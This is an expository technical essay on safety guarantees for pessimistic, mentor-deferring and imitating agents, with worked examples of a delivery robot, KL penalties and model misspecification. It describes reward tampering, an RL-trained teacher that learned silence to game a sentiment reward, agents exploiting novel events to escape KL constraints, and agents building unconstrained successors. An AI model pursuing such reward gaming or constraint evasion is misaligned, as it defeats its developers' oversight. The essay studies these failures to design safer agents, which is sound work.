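The bound is below 100% because a run of unlikely observations could make the true model look improbable, which would also push the twin out of the set. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100.

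The bound can require extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$ and its twin is $2^{10}$ times less probable than that, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to leave out no more than about one part in a hundred billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. If this raises the true model's weight to one half, the agent can leave out up to about five parts in a million.

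The designers don't have to define the event, but they need an upper limit on the time and memory a program would need to detect it. They must also include all world models that run within a matching limit, so that the twin is among them. When Cohen presented the Cohen and Hutter agent online, his example of such an event was that everyone is probably about to die.

He also pointed out that the theorem covers only actions that cause the event *immediately*. If the robot does something that will probably bring the bridge down next week, that is a separate event. The theorem can cover it too, but detecting it may take far more computation.

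The protection against an event also ends once that event has a precedent. After the mentor has crossed the bridge once, the theorem does not cover later crossings, although "crossing with a full load" would still be unprecedented if the mentor's vehicle was half empty.

Cohen and Hutter also apply pessimism to agents that might seize control of their own reward. Suppose an operator rates an agent by typing a number on a keyboard. In one world model, reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in another, it depends on the number typed. An agent that averages over both could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set assigns this plan a value no higher than its value under the operator-satisfaction model, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to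 have proved it.

### Replacing the worst case with an adversary

Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm lists every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $5\times10^{39}$ futures, which the agent must evaluate under every model in its set.

In the same online presentation, Cohen suggested replacing the minimum over models with an adversary. The adversary takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world model that fits past observations well but predicts a bad outcome for the plan. A developer could train a neural network to do this and then train the agent inside the worlds it produces. Letting the adversary fit the data less closely makes the agent more pessimistic.

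An assistant that shouldn't lie might be trained on data in which every lie earned a very low reward. These data fit both a model in which only lies people can detect earn low rewards and a model in which all lies do. The adversary picks the second because it makes lying look worse, so the assistant learns not to lie even when nobody would notice. The same argument works for tampering with rewards, if the data include attempts that earned low rewards.

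The argument holds only if the adversary finds the harsher model and the assistant's training succeeds, and Cohen and Hutter's theorems guarantee neither for neural networks. An adversary with too much freedom could also find a model in which every action leads to disaster, which would leave the agent unable to act. The developer would then have to add data showing that some actions are harmless.

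### An agent with little to gain and much to lose

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent averages over all its world models and picks the policy with the highest expected value, rather than using the worst case among a set of top models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of its models predict rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, anything new offers a small possible gain and a huge possible loss. The name "Golden Handcuffs" refers to this.

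If $L = 100$ and the weak-bridge model predicts a reward of −100 forever after a crossing, the hill road averages 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 100 = −5.21, far below the valley's 0.7. The robot would keep to the valley until the weak-bridge model's weight fell below about 0.14%, but Cohen and Hutter's robot with $\beta = 0.9$ left this model out of its set at a weight of 6%.

The agent hands over control in two cases.

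Under the *safety trigger*, a mentor chooses the next action when the agent's expected value, under the best policy it can find, is −1 or less. For example, if every policy carried the same risk of earning −100 forever and otherwise earned 1 forever, the mentor would choose once the agent put that risk at about 2%.

The *random trigger* applies with probability $\eta(t)$ at step $t$, whatever the agent believes. A mentor then takes over for $H(t)$ steps, with

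$$\eta(t)=t^{-1/3},\qquad H(t)=\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

The table shows what this means for $\gamma = 0.9$. The last column ignores the safety trigger.

| Step | Probability of a random handover | Length in steps | Share of steps that the mentor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.5 | 56% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 23 | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 35 | 3% |

The mentor's share of decisions goes to 0, but slowly. A robot that made one decision a day would still leave more than half of them to its mentor after almost three years.

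The random trigger is necessary because the safety trigger never applies while things are going well. A robot that earns 0.7 in the valley has an expected value of 0.7, so it has no safety reason to hand control to the mentor. Without the random trigger, it would never find out that the hill road is clear. AIXI gets stuck similarly under the bad starting beliefs from the first section, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding good exploration can reduce such problems. In the Golden Handcuffs agent, the mentor does the exploring. The handovers grow longer over time because a mentor's strategy may produce reward only after many steps.

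### How often the safety trigger can apply

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger applies is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

over the agent's whole life, where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. With $L = 100$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-20}$, this comes to about 13,900 steps.

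The bound holds because models that predict a negative reward on the next step lose weight to the others when the reward turns out not to be negative. Over the agent's whole life, the probabilities it gives to a negative reward on the next step add up to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, or 13.9, on average. The agent also considers rewards further ahead, where it takes longer to prove a prediction wrong, and allowing for this multiplies the limit by $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, to 139. The safety trigger applies only if the agent's discounted probability of negative rewards is at least $1/L$, or 1%, so a total of 139 allows for at most 13,900 such steps.

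The paper also bounds how far the agent falls short of its best mentor, which Cohen and Hutter couldn't do for their agent. With several mentors, the agent eventually matches or beats each of them almost all the time. The number of steps at which it is noticeably worse than the best mentor grows slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far.

However, the constants in this bound are enormous. The theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, but each is at most 1, so the limit is uninformative until it falls below $T$. For one mentor and the numbers above, this takes about $2.6\times10^{17}$ steps, or 8 billion years at one step per second. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will do better than this, though it may do far better in practice.

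### Measuring novelty by the length of a description

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result depends on a measure of novelty called *stopping complexity*, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with the example of telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "Take the $N$th exit" works for any exit, but the message gets longer as $N$ grows. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short even if the bridge is very far away. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because a driver who reaches that exit can't yet know it is the last one.

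The stopping complexity of a moment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and stops exactly there. A low stopping complexity means the moment is novel. The robot's 7,483rd morning in the valley is ordinary, so a program has to count to it, and writing down the number takes about 13 bits. A program that stops the first time the robot reaches the hill bridge is the same length whether that happens on day 10 or day 10,000.

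The measure also has odd results. The robot's first few mornings count as novel, and so does its $2^{20}$th morning, even if nothing happens then, because $2^{20}$ has a very short description.

The agent's models include every environment that a program can approximate, and a model that takes $k$ bits to write down starts with a weight of $2^{-k}$. The safety proof takes any model that fits the history so far and adds a program that reads the history and stops at the present moment. The combined model makes the same predictions as the original until the program stops, then predicts a reward of $-L$ forever. It takes only a few more bits to write down than the original and fits all past observations equally well. If the present moment is novel, the agent must therefore assign a substantial probability to disaster starting now.

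Write $M$ for the probability that a random program would stop at exactly this moment, and $c$ for the number of bits it takes to join the two programs. The agent's expected value is then at most

$$1-(L+1)\,2^{-c}M$$

If $M$ is at least $2^{c+1}/(L+1)$, this is −1 or less and the mentor takes over. The same calculation applies just after an action, so the agent never chooses an action this novel.

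The combined model works like the twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof, except that it doesn't have to be among the agent's most probable models. It can be very improbable, as long as $L$ is large enough to make up for it. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their safety bound, unlike the earlier one, doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

### The price of covering more events

The agent never causes an event $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

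$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event, and $C$ is a fixed overhead. With $L = 100$, the event and the overhead together must fit into 6 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. To cover more complicated events, the designers have to raise $L$, but this also raises the limit on safety deferrals. The table keeps $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-20}$.

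| $K(E)+C$ in bits | Smallest sufficient $L$ | Limit on expected safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 8,900 |
| 20 | 1 million | 145 million |
| 50 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $1.6\times10^{17}$ |

The actual number of deferrals could be much smaller than the limit. But each extra bit of description doubles the $L$ that the proof requires, and a realistic description of a catastrophe would take far more than 50 bits.

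If $L$ is larger than necessary, one precedent isn't enough to lift the restriction on the agent, because the second and third occurrences of an event also have short descriptions and so still count as fairly novel. If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum for an event, the theorem leaves the first 37 occurrences to the mentors.

### What the triggers respond to, and what the agents learn

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
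|---|---|---|
| Defers for safety when | every plan has a worst case of 0 | the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less |
| Defers to learn when | a sampled mentor beats the agent's worst case by a random margin | a random draw with probability $t^{-1/3}$ comes up |
| Needs a model of the mentor | yes | no |

Both safety rules respond to the agent's own beliefs about danger, but the two learning rules differ more. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks more often when it thinks the mentor might earn much more reward than it can, and hardly ever when it expects to learn nothing useful. This saves the mentor's time, but it requires the agent to have the right idea of what the mentor might do. The robot with two mentor models stopped asking after it saw the mentor take the valley once. If the mentor discovered the hill road a year later, this robot would never find out, because neither model allows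 the mentor to change its mind. Cohen and Hutter's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the true mentor is among the agent's mentor models.

The Golden Handcuffs robot would keep handing control to the mentor at random, so it would eventually see the mentor take the hill. It would also hand over control on many mornings when there was nothing to learn.

Both agents observe the results of their own actions and the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's predictions become accurate for its own policy, and for any other policy that its behaviour keeps following with at least some fixed probability. The Golden Handcuffs proof uses the random handovers in a similar way, to limit how wrong the agent can be about its mentors' policies. Neither theorem implies that an agent's beliefs about other actions will improve. If the mentor never drives over the hill, both robots can go on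 believing that the bridge is weak. The guarantees still hold, because they compare the agent only with its mentors.

All these results assume that the true environment has some weight at the start.

### Objections and open problems

The main objection is that these agents can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen give the example of an achievement that requires superhuman ability. If no mentor can produce it, and its description is short enough for the chosen $L$, the agent won't produce it either. They suggest that more capable or adventurous mentors might help, if somebody can verify that those mentors are safe.

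Cohen raised a similar worry when presenting the earlier Cohen and Hutter agent. He wrote that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human, and that it would need more observations before it started to act. In a comment there, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that such an agent might always defer. The theorem rules this out in the long run for any fixed $\beta$ below 1, but the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would be willing to wait.

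A defender of pessimism can reply that it is safer for a robot to ask its mentor too often than too rarely. Needless questions waste the mentor's time, but the developers will notice them and can lower $\beta$ or $L$, whereas a robot that asks too rarely may destroy itself before anyone notices. This reply is convincing where waiting is safe, as it is at a depot, but weaker for a robot that stops on a railway crossing and can't reach its mentor.

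The guarantees also depend on what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors only have to know a safe action when their turn comes, whereas a human overseer who blocks dangerous actions would have to recognise every one. But each mentor takes over in a situation that the agent and the other mentors have created, and that it may never have got into by itself. The paper leaves open how realistic it is to expect mentors to avoid every catastrophe under these conditions.

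The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate its reasoning well enough for developers to build something similar. They say that only experiments can show whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists.

The last problem is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. The safety theorem would leave building the first such successor to the mentors, but only if $L$ is large enough to cover the description of that event. If $L$ is too small, the agent might build one itself, and a mentor who took control of the original agent could still be unable to stop the successor.

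## What does an agent that imitates its mentor fail to find out?

The agents in the last section pursue rewards and sometimes hand control to a mentor. An imitator ignores rewards and tries to do whatever the mentor would do. In the simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, developers record situations and the mentor's actions in them, train a model to predict the action from the situation, and have the agent take the predicted action. Language models start out in much the same way, by learning to predict the next piece of text that people wrote.

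None of this requires a world model. Suppose the mentor drove all 402 trips in the delivery robot's log. A robot that copies the mentor's habits takes the hill road about once in 200 mornings and the valley road otherwise. The mentor might avoid the hill because of the weak bridge, because of traffic or out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so the robot doesn't learn which is right. If the mentor crossed the bridge only with half a load, and the log doesn't record loads, the robot will eventually cross it with a full load.

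### How small mistakes add up

A mistake can put an imitator in a situation its mentor never encountered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator errs once in 1,000 steps on the mentor's usual route, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake because it has no data on how to recover. It averages about 4.9 mistakes over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if its mistakes had no lasting effect. Over 1,000 steps, it averages about 368.

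*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) includes two examples of this from video games. In a racing game, an imitator trained on a person's laps kept falling off the track. More laps didn't help, because they were all alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Mario game, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

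Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the imitator act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the imitator reaches. The imitator then trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the bound on DAgger's errors grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

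DAgger gets these answers by letting the imitator make mistakes. The game put the kart back on the track after every fall, but a delivery robot may not be able to try again after a mistake. The expert's answers also show only how the expert would respond to a mistake, not what any other response would lead to.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) revised the quadratic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They assume that the mentor's policy is among the imitator's candidate policies, and they train with the *log loss*, which penalises a model for giving the mentor's actions a low probability. If the mentor always acts the same way in the same situation and the imitator uses one policy throughout, the loss of reward grows at most in proportion to the task's length. Without further assumptions, questioning the mentor interactively can't improve on this guarantee.

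The reason is easiest to see with a finite list of candidate policies, none of which acts at random. Each recorded trip rules out every candidate that departs from the mentor anywhere along it. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 trips, there is a 99% chance that every remaining candidate departs from the mentor on at most about 1.2% of trips, regardless of how many steps a trip has.

This argument fails if no candidate matches the mentor. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error can then grow with length again, including in language models. If the best available model has a squared error of 0.0001 over a whole text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary training may produce one with an error of about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Other training methods could in principle avoid this growth, but the paper gives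 evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid most of it.

Robots face a further problem because they choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the mentor acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own mentor. The demonstrations don't reveal which world the imitator is in, and any simple policy that copies them closely makes one of the two worlds unstable.

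The proof works only if the imitator doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. An imitator that knew this could avoid the exponential growth, so an imitator can need a world model even if it only aims to copy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both this remedy and another, in which the imitator commits to several actions at a time.

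### Acting only where models of the mentor agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator designed for environments that never restart. The imitator applies the pessimism of Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent to predictions about the mentor.

The imitator starts with a list of possible mentor policies and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the mentor acts. It keeps a policy in its top set $\Pi^\alpha$ if that policy's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of it and all policies ranked above it. It then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it, and asks the mentor with the probability left over:

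$$\pi^i(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a\pi^i(a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot has two models of its mentor and $\alpha = 0.1$, so both are in the top set.

| | Valley | Hill | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B (weight 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| What the robot does | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each time the robot asks and the mentor takes the valley road, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 1.5. After four such answers in a row, B's weight is below 0.08 and B drops out of the set. The robot then follows A and never asks again.

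If B is the true model, the mentor's first four answers will all be "valley" 13% of the time. The robot then stops asking and never corrects its false belief about the mentor, because it learns only from the mentor's actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of the true model ever dropping out is at most $\alpha$ divided by that model's starting weight, which is a third here. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 lowers this limit to 0.3%, but the robot then needs 15 valley answers in a row before it stops asking.

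While the true model stays in the set, the robot never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would. The total probability of the action can still be higher, because the mentor may also choose it when the robot asks. If A is right, the robot takes the hill road on 10% of mornings by itself and on another 3% because the mentor chooses it, while the mentor alone would take it on 10%. Such differences could add up over a long life, so the guarantee depends on the robot asking less and less. The paper proves that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the robot's whole life has a finite expected value.

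In the paper's toy experiment, the mentor is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the travel agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible mentors. A client quits if there is clear evidence that the recommendations don't follow the travel agent's pattern.

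With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked its mentor about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Clients request a recommendation on three steps in eight, so it asked on about 4% of those steps. In one run, it was still quite cautious at step 1,000. Its most probable model gave one combination of features for the second client a 22% chance, but other models in the set gave it anywhere from 11% to 44%, so the imitator limited its own probability to 11%.

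The theorem is far less informative than the experiment. If all mentors start with equal weight, its limit on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$. By another theorem, events that are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is also loose. With two actions, only 100 steps, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a true model that starts with half the weight, it limits only events the mentor would cause with probability below about $10^{-4600}$. The protection against actions the mentor would *never* take is much stronger, because the true model gives them probability zero, so the minimum is also zero.

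All of this assumes that the true mentor is on the list, which the experiment ensured by design. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the assumption is often unrealistic because a computer model will rarely match a person exactly.

### A reward-seeking agent on an imitator's leash

An imitator can't be much better than its mentor. Developers of language models therefore usually train an imitator on human text first, and then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while keeping it close to the original. The standard measure of closeness is the *KL divergence*,

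$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original imitator, or *base model*, and $\pi$ the new policy. If the new policy always does something that the base model does once in 22,026 times, the divergence is $\ln 22{,}026$, or 10 *nats*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026.

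Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the penalty does. If training maximises expected reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Suppose the base model gives a polite reply with probability 0.999 and a strange one with probability 0.001, and a faulty reward model scores the polite reply 0.5 and the strange one 1. The trained model then gives the strange reply 13% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and 96% of the time at $\tau = 0.05$. If the base model had given the strange reply with probability 0, the trained model would never give it, whatever its reward.

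The protection therefore depends on the base model giving bad actions a very low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a good Bayesian imitator can't do this in new situations. Suppose the delivery robot's mentor would never drive past a "road closed" sign, but no such sign has come up yet. An imitator that averages over its models of the mentor might put the chance at 0.5%. This is an excellent prediction, with a divergence of only 0.005 nats between mentor and imitator. But a reward-seeking agent can drive past the sign every time while diverging from the imitator by 5.3 nats, although its divergence from the real mentor would be infinite.

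Their theorem uses a construction like the one in the last section's safety proofs. It adds a few lines of code to any model of the mentor, so that the model switches to maximising reward the first time it snows. Past data can't count against the new model. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the new models a combined probability of about one in a billion. The agent can then wait for snow and maximise reward while diverging from the imitator by at most 30 bits, or 21 nats, over its entire life.

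According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy gets arbitrarily close to the highest reward the agent's world model predicts. This policy's total divergence from the imitator is at most the length of the code needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target reward, plus a constant. This bound doesn't depend on how the mentor would really behave or how long the agent acts.

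More training data helps very little. As the data grows, simple events stop being unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The same construction that made Ebtekar and Cohen's agent wary of novelty therefore creates a loophole for a KL-constrained agent, because here the improbable model permits an action instead of giving the agent a reason to avoid it.

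### The teacher that stopped talking

To look for this effect, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the base model for the teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another program rated the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

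With 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the other program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Rewards add up across replies, so 20 empty replies earn 10 points, while five warm ones worth 0.9 each earn 4.5. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only part of the time.

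GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the less heavily trained teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 85% | 71% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 89% | 96% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82% | 86% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation, the divergence per token halved, but empty replies became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat budget. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance.

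A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the agent moved further from real people than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. The theory also claims that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, but the experiment doesn't show this, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The experiment also tested only one base model, with a reward that was easy to exploit.

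### Why asking for help closes the loophole

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. At the "road closed" sign, the true model of the mentor assigns zero probability to driving on. If that model is in the top set, the minimum probability across the set is also zero, and the agent cannot drive on under any finite KL budget.

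The general proof relies on the pessimistic imitator never giving an action a higher probability than the true mentor does. Dividing by the imitator's probabilities instead of the mentor's can therefore only increase the divergence, so an agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the mentor. Models that switch to maximising reward when it snows no longer help the agent, because one model that gives an action zero probability is enough to rule it out, however many others allow it.

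The models may disagree so much that every action has a minimum of zero. No action is then permitted, so the agent must be able to decline to act, and ideally it asks the mentor.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. Several networks trained on the same data could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter raises a version of the last section's objection about good novelty. The commenter argues that people can recognise a cure for malaria or a won chess game even if they would never have made the moves that led to it, and that a rule against strange moves would forbid those moves too.

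### Related methods for language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use parts of this idea. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an output from the average of several models and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratings from the models that rate it lowest. It abstains after a set number of failed tries. With only the lowest rating and one try, it reproduces the table for the robot above: valley 60%, hill 10%, abstain 30%. With five tries, it abstains only 0.2% of the time, but the hill's share rises to 14%, which is more than model A allows. When all tries fail, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) abstains only half the time and otherwise returns one of the rejected outputs.

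*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) disputes the need for a KL penalty, which discourages a language model from moving away from its base model. A model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty, but one trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without it. The best policies had moved far from the base model, so a tight limit would have excluded them. Distance from an imitator such as the base model is therefore a crude measure of danger, but without a limit on that distance, safety depends on the reward model being pessimistic in the right places.

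A KL penalty can prevent an agent from asking for help. If the people in the training data never hand over a decision, the base model gives that action zero probability, so the penalty for taking it is infinite. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an action for abstaining and avoids this problem by applying the penalty only to the ordinary tokens.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems to use a fallback when it is unsure. The model also used the fallback on unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other subjects. At its most cautious reported setting, it scored 0.68 on a combined measure of whether it abstained when, and only when, it should, compared with 0.59 for a standard model. It learned from rewards in training when to abstain, so it has no guarantee like the pessimistic imitator's. None of these methods implements that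 imitator, so their results don't test its guarantee.

### Errors about the mentor and errors about the world

An imitator can be wrong about what its mentor would do, and an agent that plans with a world model can be wrong about what its actions would lead to. Both kinds of robot may agree with the mentor on all 400 mornings in the valley. If a landslide then closes the valley road, they will have learned little from those mornings about whether the mentor would take the hill or whether the bridge would hold.

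If the mentor says to wait at the depot, the imitator knows to wait. The planner still doesn't know whether the bridge is weak, because the mentor may just be careful. If a loaded lorry crosses safely, the planner learns that the bridge is strong enough, but the imitator still doesn't know what the mentor would do. And if the mentor wrongly believes the bridge is safe, an imitator that predicts the mentor correctly will drive onto it too.

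The pessimistic imitator asks the mentor only when its models of the mentor disagree. If they all predict that a mentor who finds one road closed will take the other, the robot takes the open road over the hill without asking.

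## What if the true environment is outside the agent's model class, and could the agent notice?

Most of the guarantees in the last two sections assume that the true environment, or the true mentor, is among the models the agent considers. The agent's designers must choose those models in advance, and they will probably leave out the true one. For example, none of the robot's models in the first section included the wear on the wooden bridge.

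### Certainty in the closest model

Bayes' rule only compares models with one another, so it can make an agent certain of a false one. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that if none of the models is true, belief concentrates on whichever is closest to the truth. Closeness means the KL divergence of the last section, now measured from the true distribution of observations to the one a model predicts.

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) states the theorem with a rate. If every model in a group is at least $\rho$ farther from the truth than the closest model is, the group's combined weight after $t$ observations shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\rho t}$.

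In their example, an agent watches flips of a fair coin but considers only four probabilities of heads. The last column is for an agent that starts with equal weight on each of the four and sees 50 heads in the first 100 flips.

| Candidate probability of heads | Divergence from the fair coin | Weight after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.000004 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.0013 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.9987 |
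| 0.9 | 0.511 | below $10^{-20}$ |

The agent is now almost certain that the coin comes up heads 60% of the time. This also removes its pessimism, because Cohen and Hutter's rule with $\beta = 0.99$ would keep only the 0.6 model in its set, and the worst case would be the same as the best guess. Disagreement between the models, weighted by their probability, has nearly vanished too.

If the coin is fair and the agent's only models put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75, both are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds of the 0.75 model against the 0.25 model, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 flips, the odds favor one model or the other by at least 81 to 1 about three quarters of the time. But the lead keeps changing between heads and tails, so the agent never stops switching between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

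Non-Bayesian agents can have this problem too. Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the model that makes the data most probable, ends up at the same closest model.

### When the closest model depends on what the agent does

A coin behaves the same whatever the agent believes about it. An agent that acts also influences its own data, and a different set of actions can make a different model the closest. Write $\sigma(a)$ for the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$, and $K(\theta,a)$ for the divergence between the true results of $a$ and those that model $\theta$ predicts. The closest models are then

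$$\Theta_m(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,K(\theta,a)$$

The shares $\sigma$ form a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief puts all its weight on models in $\Theta_m(\sigma)$ and makes every action the agent takes look optimal. These models only have to predict the results of those actions as well as the class allows, whereas a self-confirming equilibrium requires exact predictions. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

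One of their examples is a seller that can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller assumes that sales equal $\alpha-\beta\times\text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true averages has $\alpha=42$ and $\beta=4$, which the seller has ruled out.

If the seller always charges 2, the line with $\alpha=40$ and $\beta=3$ fits its data perfectly. That line predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller switches. If it always charges 10, the lines that fit its data predict revenue of 54 to 60 at a price of 2, so it switches back. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one round out of 36. The closest line then predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the seller has no reason to prefer either. It keeps trying both prices,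 but its revenue predictions stay wrong because no line it considers fits the data from both.

A false model can also fit perfectly. Esponda and Pouzo describe an overconfident worker whose output averages (ability + effort) × return. Suppose ability and return are both 1, but the worker is sure its ability is 2 and tries to learn only the return. If effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, the best effort equals the return, so the worker should choose 1. At that effort, output averages 2. The worker believes the average is (2 + 1) × return, so it infers a return of 0.67 and lowers its effort to match. Output then falls to 1.67, and the worker infers a return of 0.625. Its estimate and effort keep falling until both settle at 0.618. There it expects an average output of (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618, which equals the true average of (1 + 0.618) × 1.

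Such agents can have the same problem even when they plan ahead. Esponda and Pouzo show that a patient agent, which values what it could learn from an experiment, also ends up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the frequencies of its actions converge and the models tied for closest to the true environment predict the same results for the actions it takes.

### Where the guarantees for deferring agents break

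Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on safety deferrals is proportional to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. Deferrals are limited because the true model tends to gain weight when the agent predicts worse than it does, and that weight can't rise above 1. Even for a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$, the logarithm is only about 693. At a starting weight of zero, the logarithm is infinite, so the bound no longer limits deferrals. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

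A nearly true model helps only for a while. If it diverges from the truth by $\delta$ nats per step and starts with weight $w$, the budget after $T$ steps is $\ln(1/w)+\delta T$. With $L=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit on deferrals is 1,000 times the budget. A divergence of 0.001 nats per step therefore raises the limit by one deferral per step, so it no longer rules out an agent that defers at every step.

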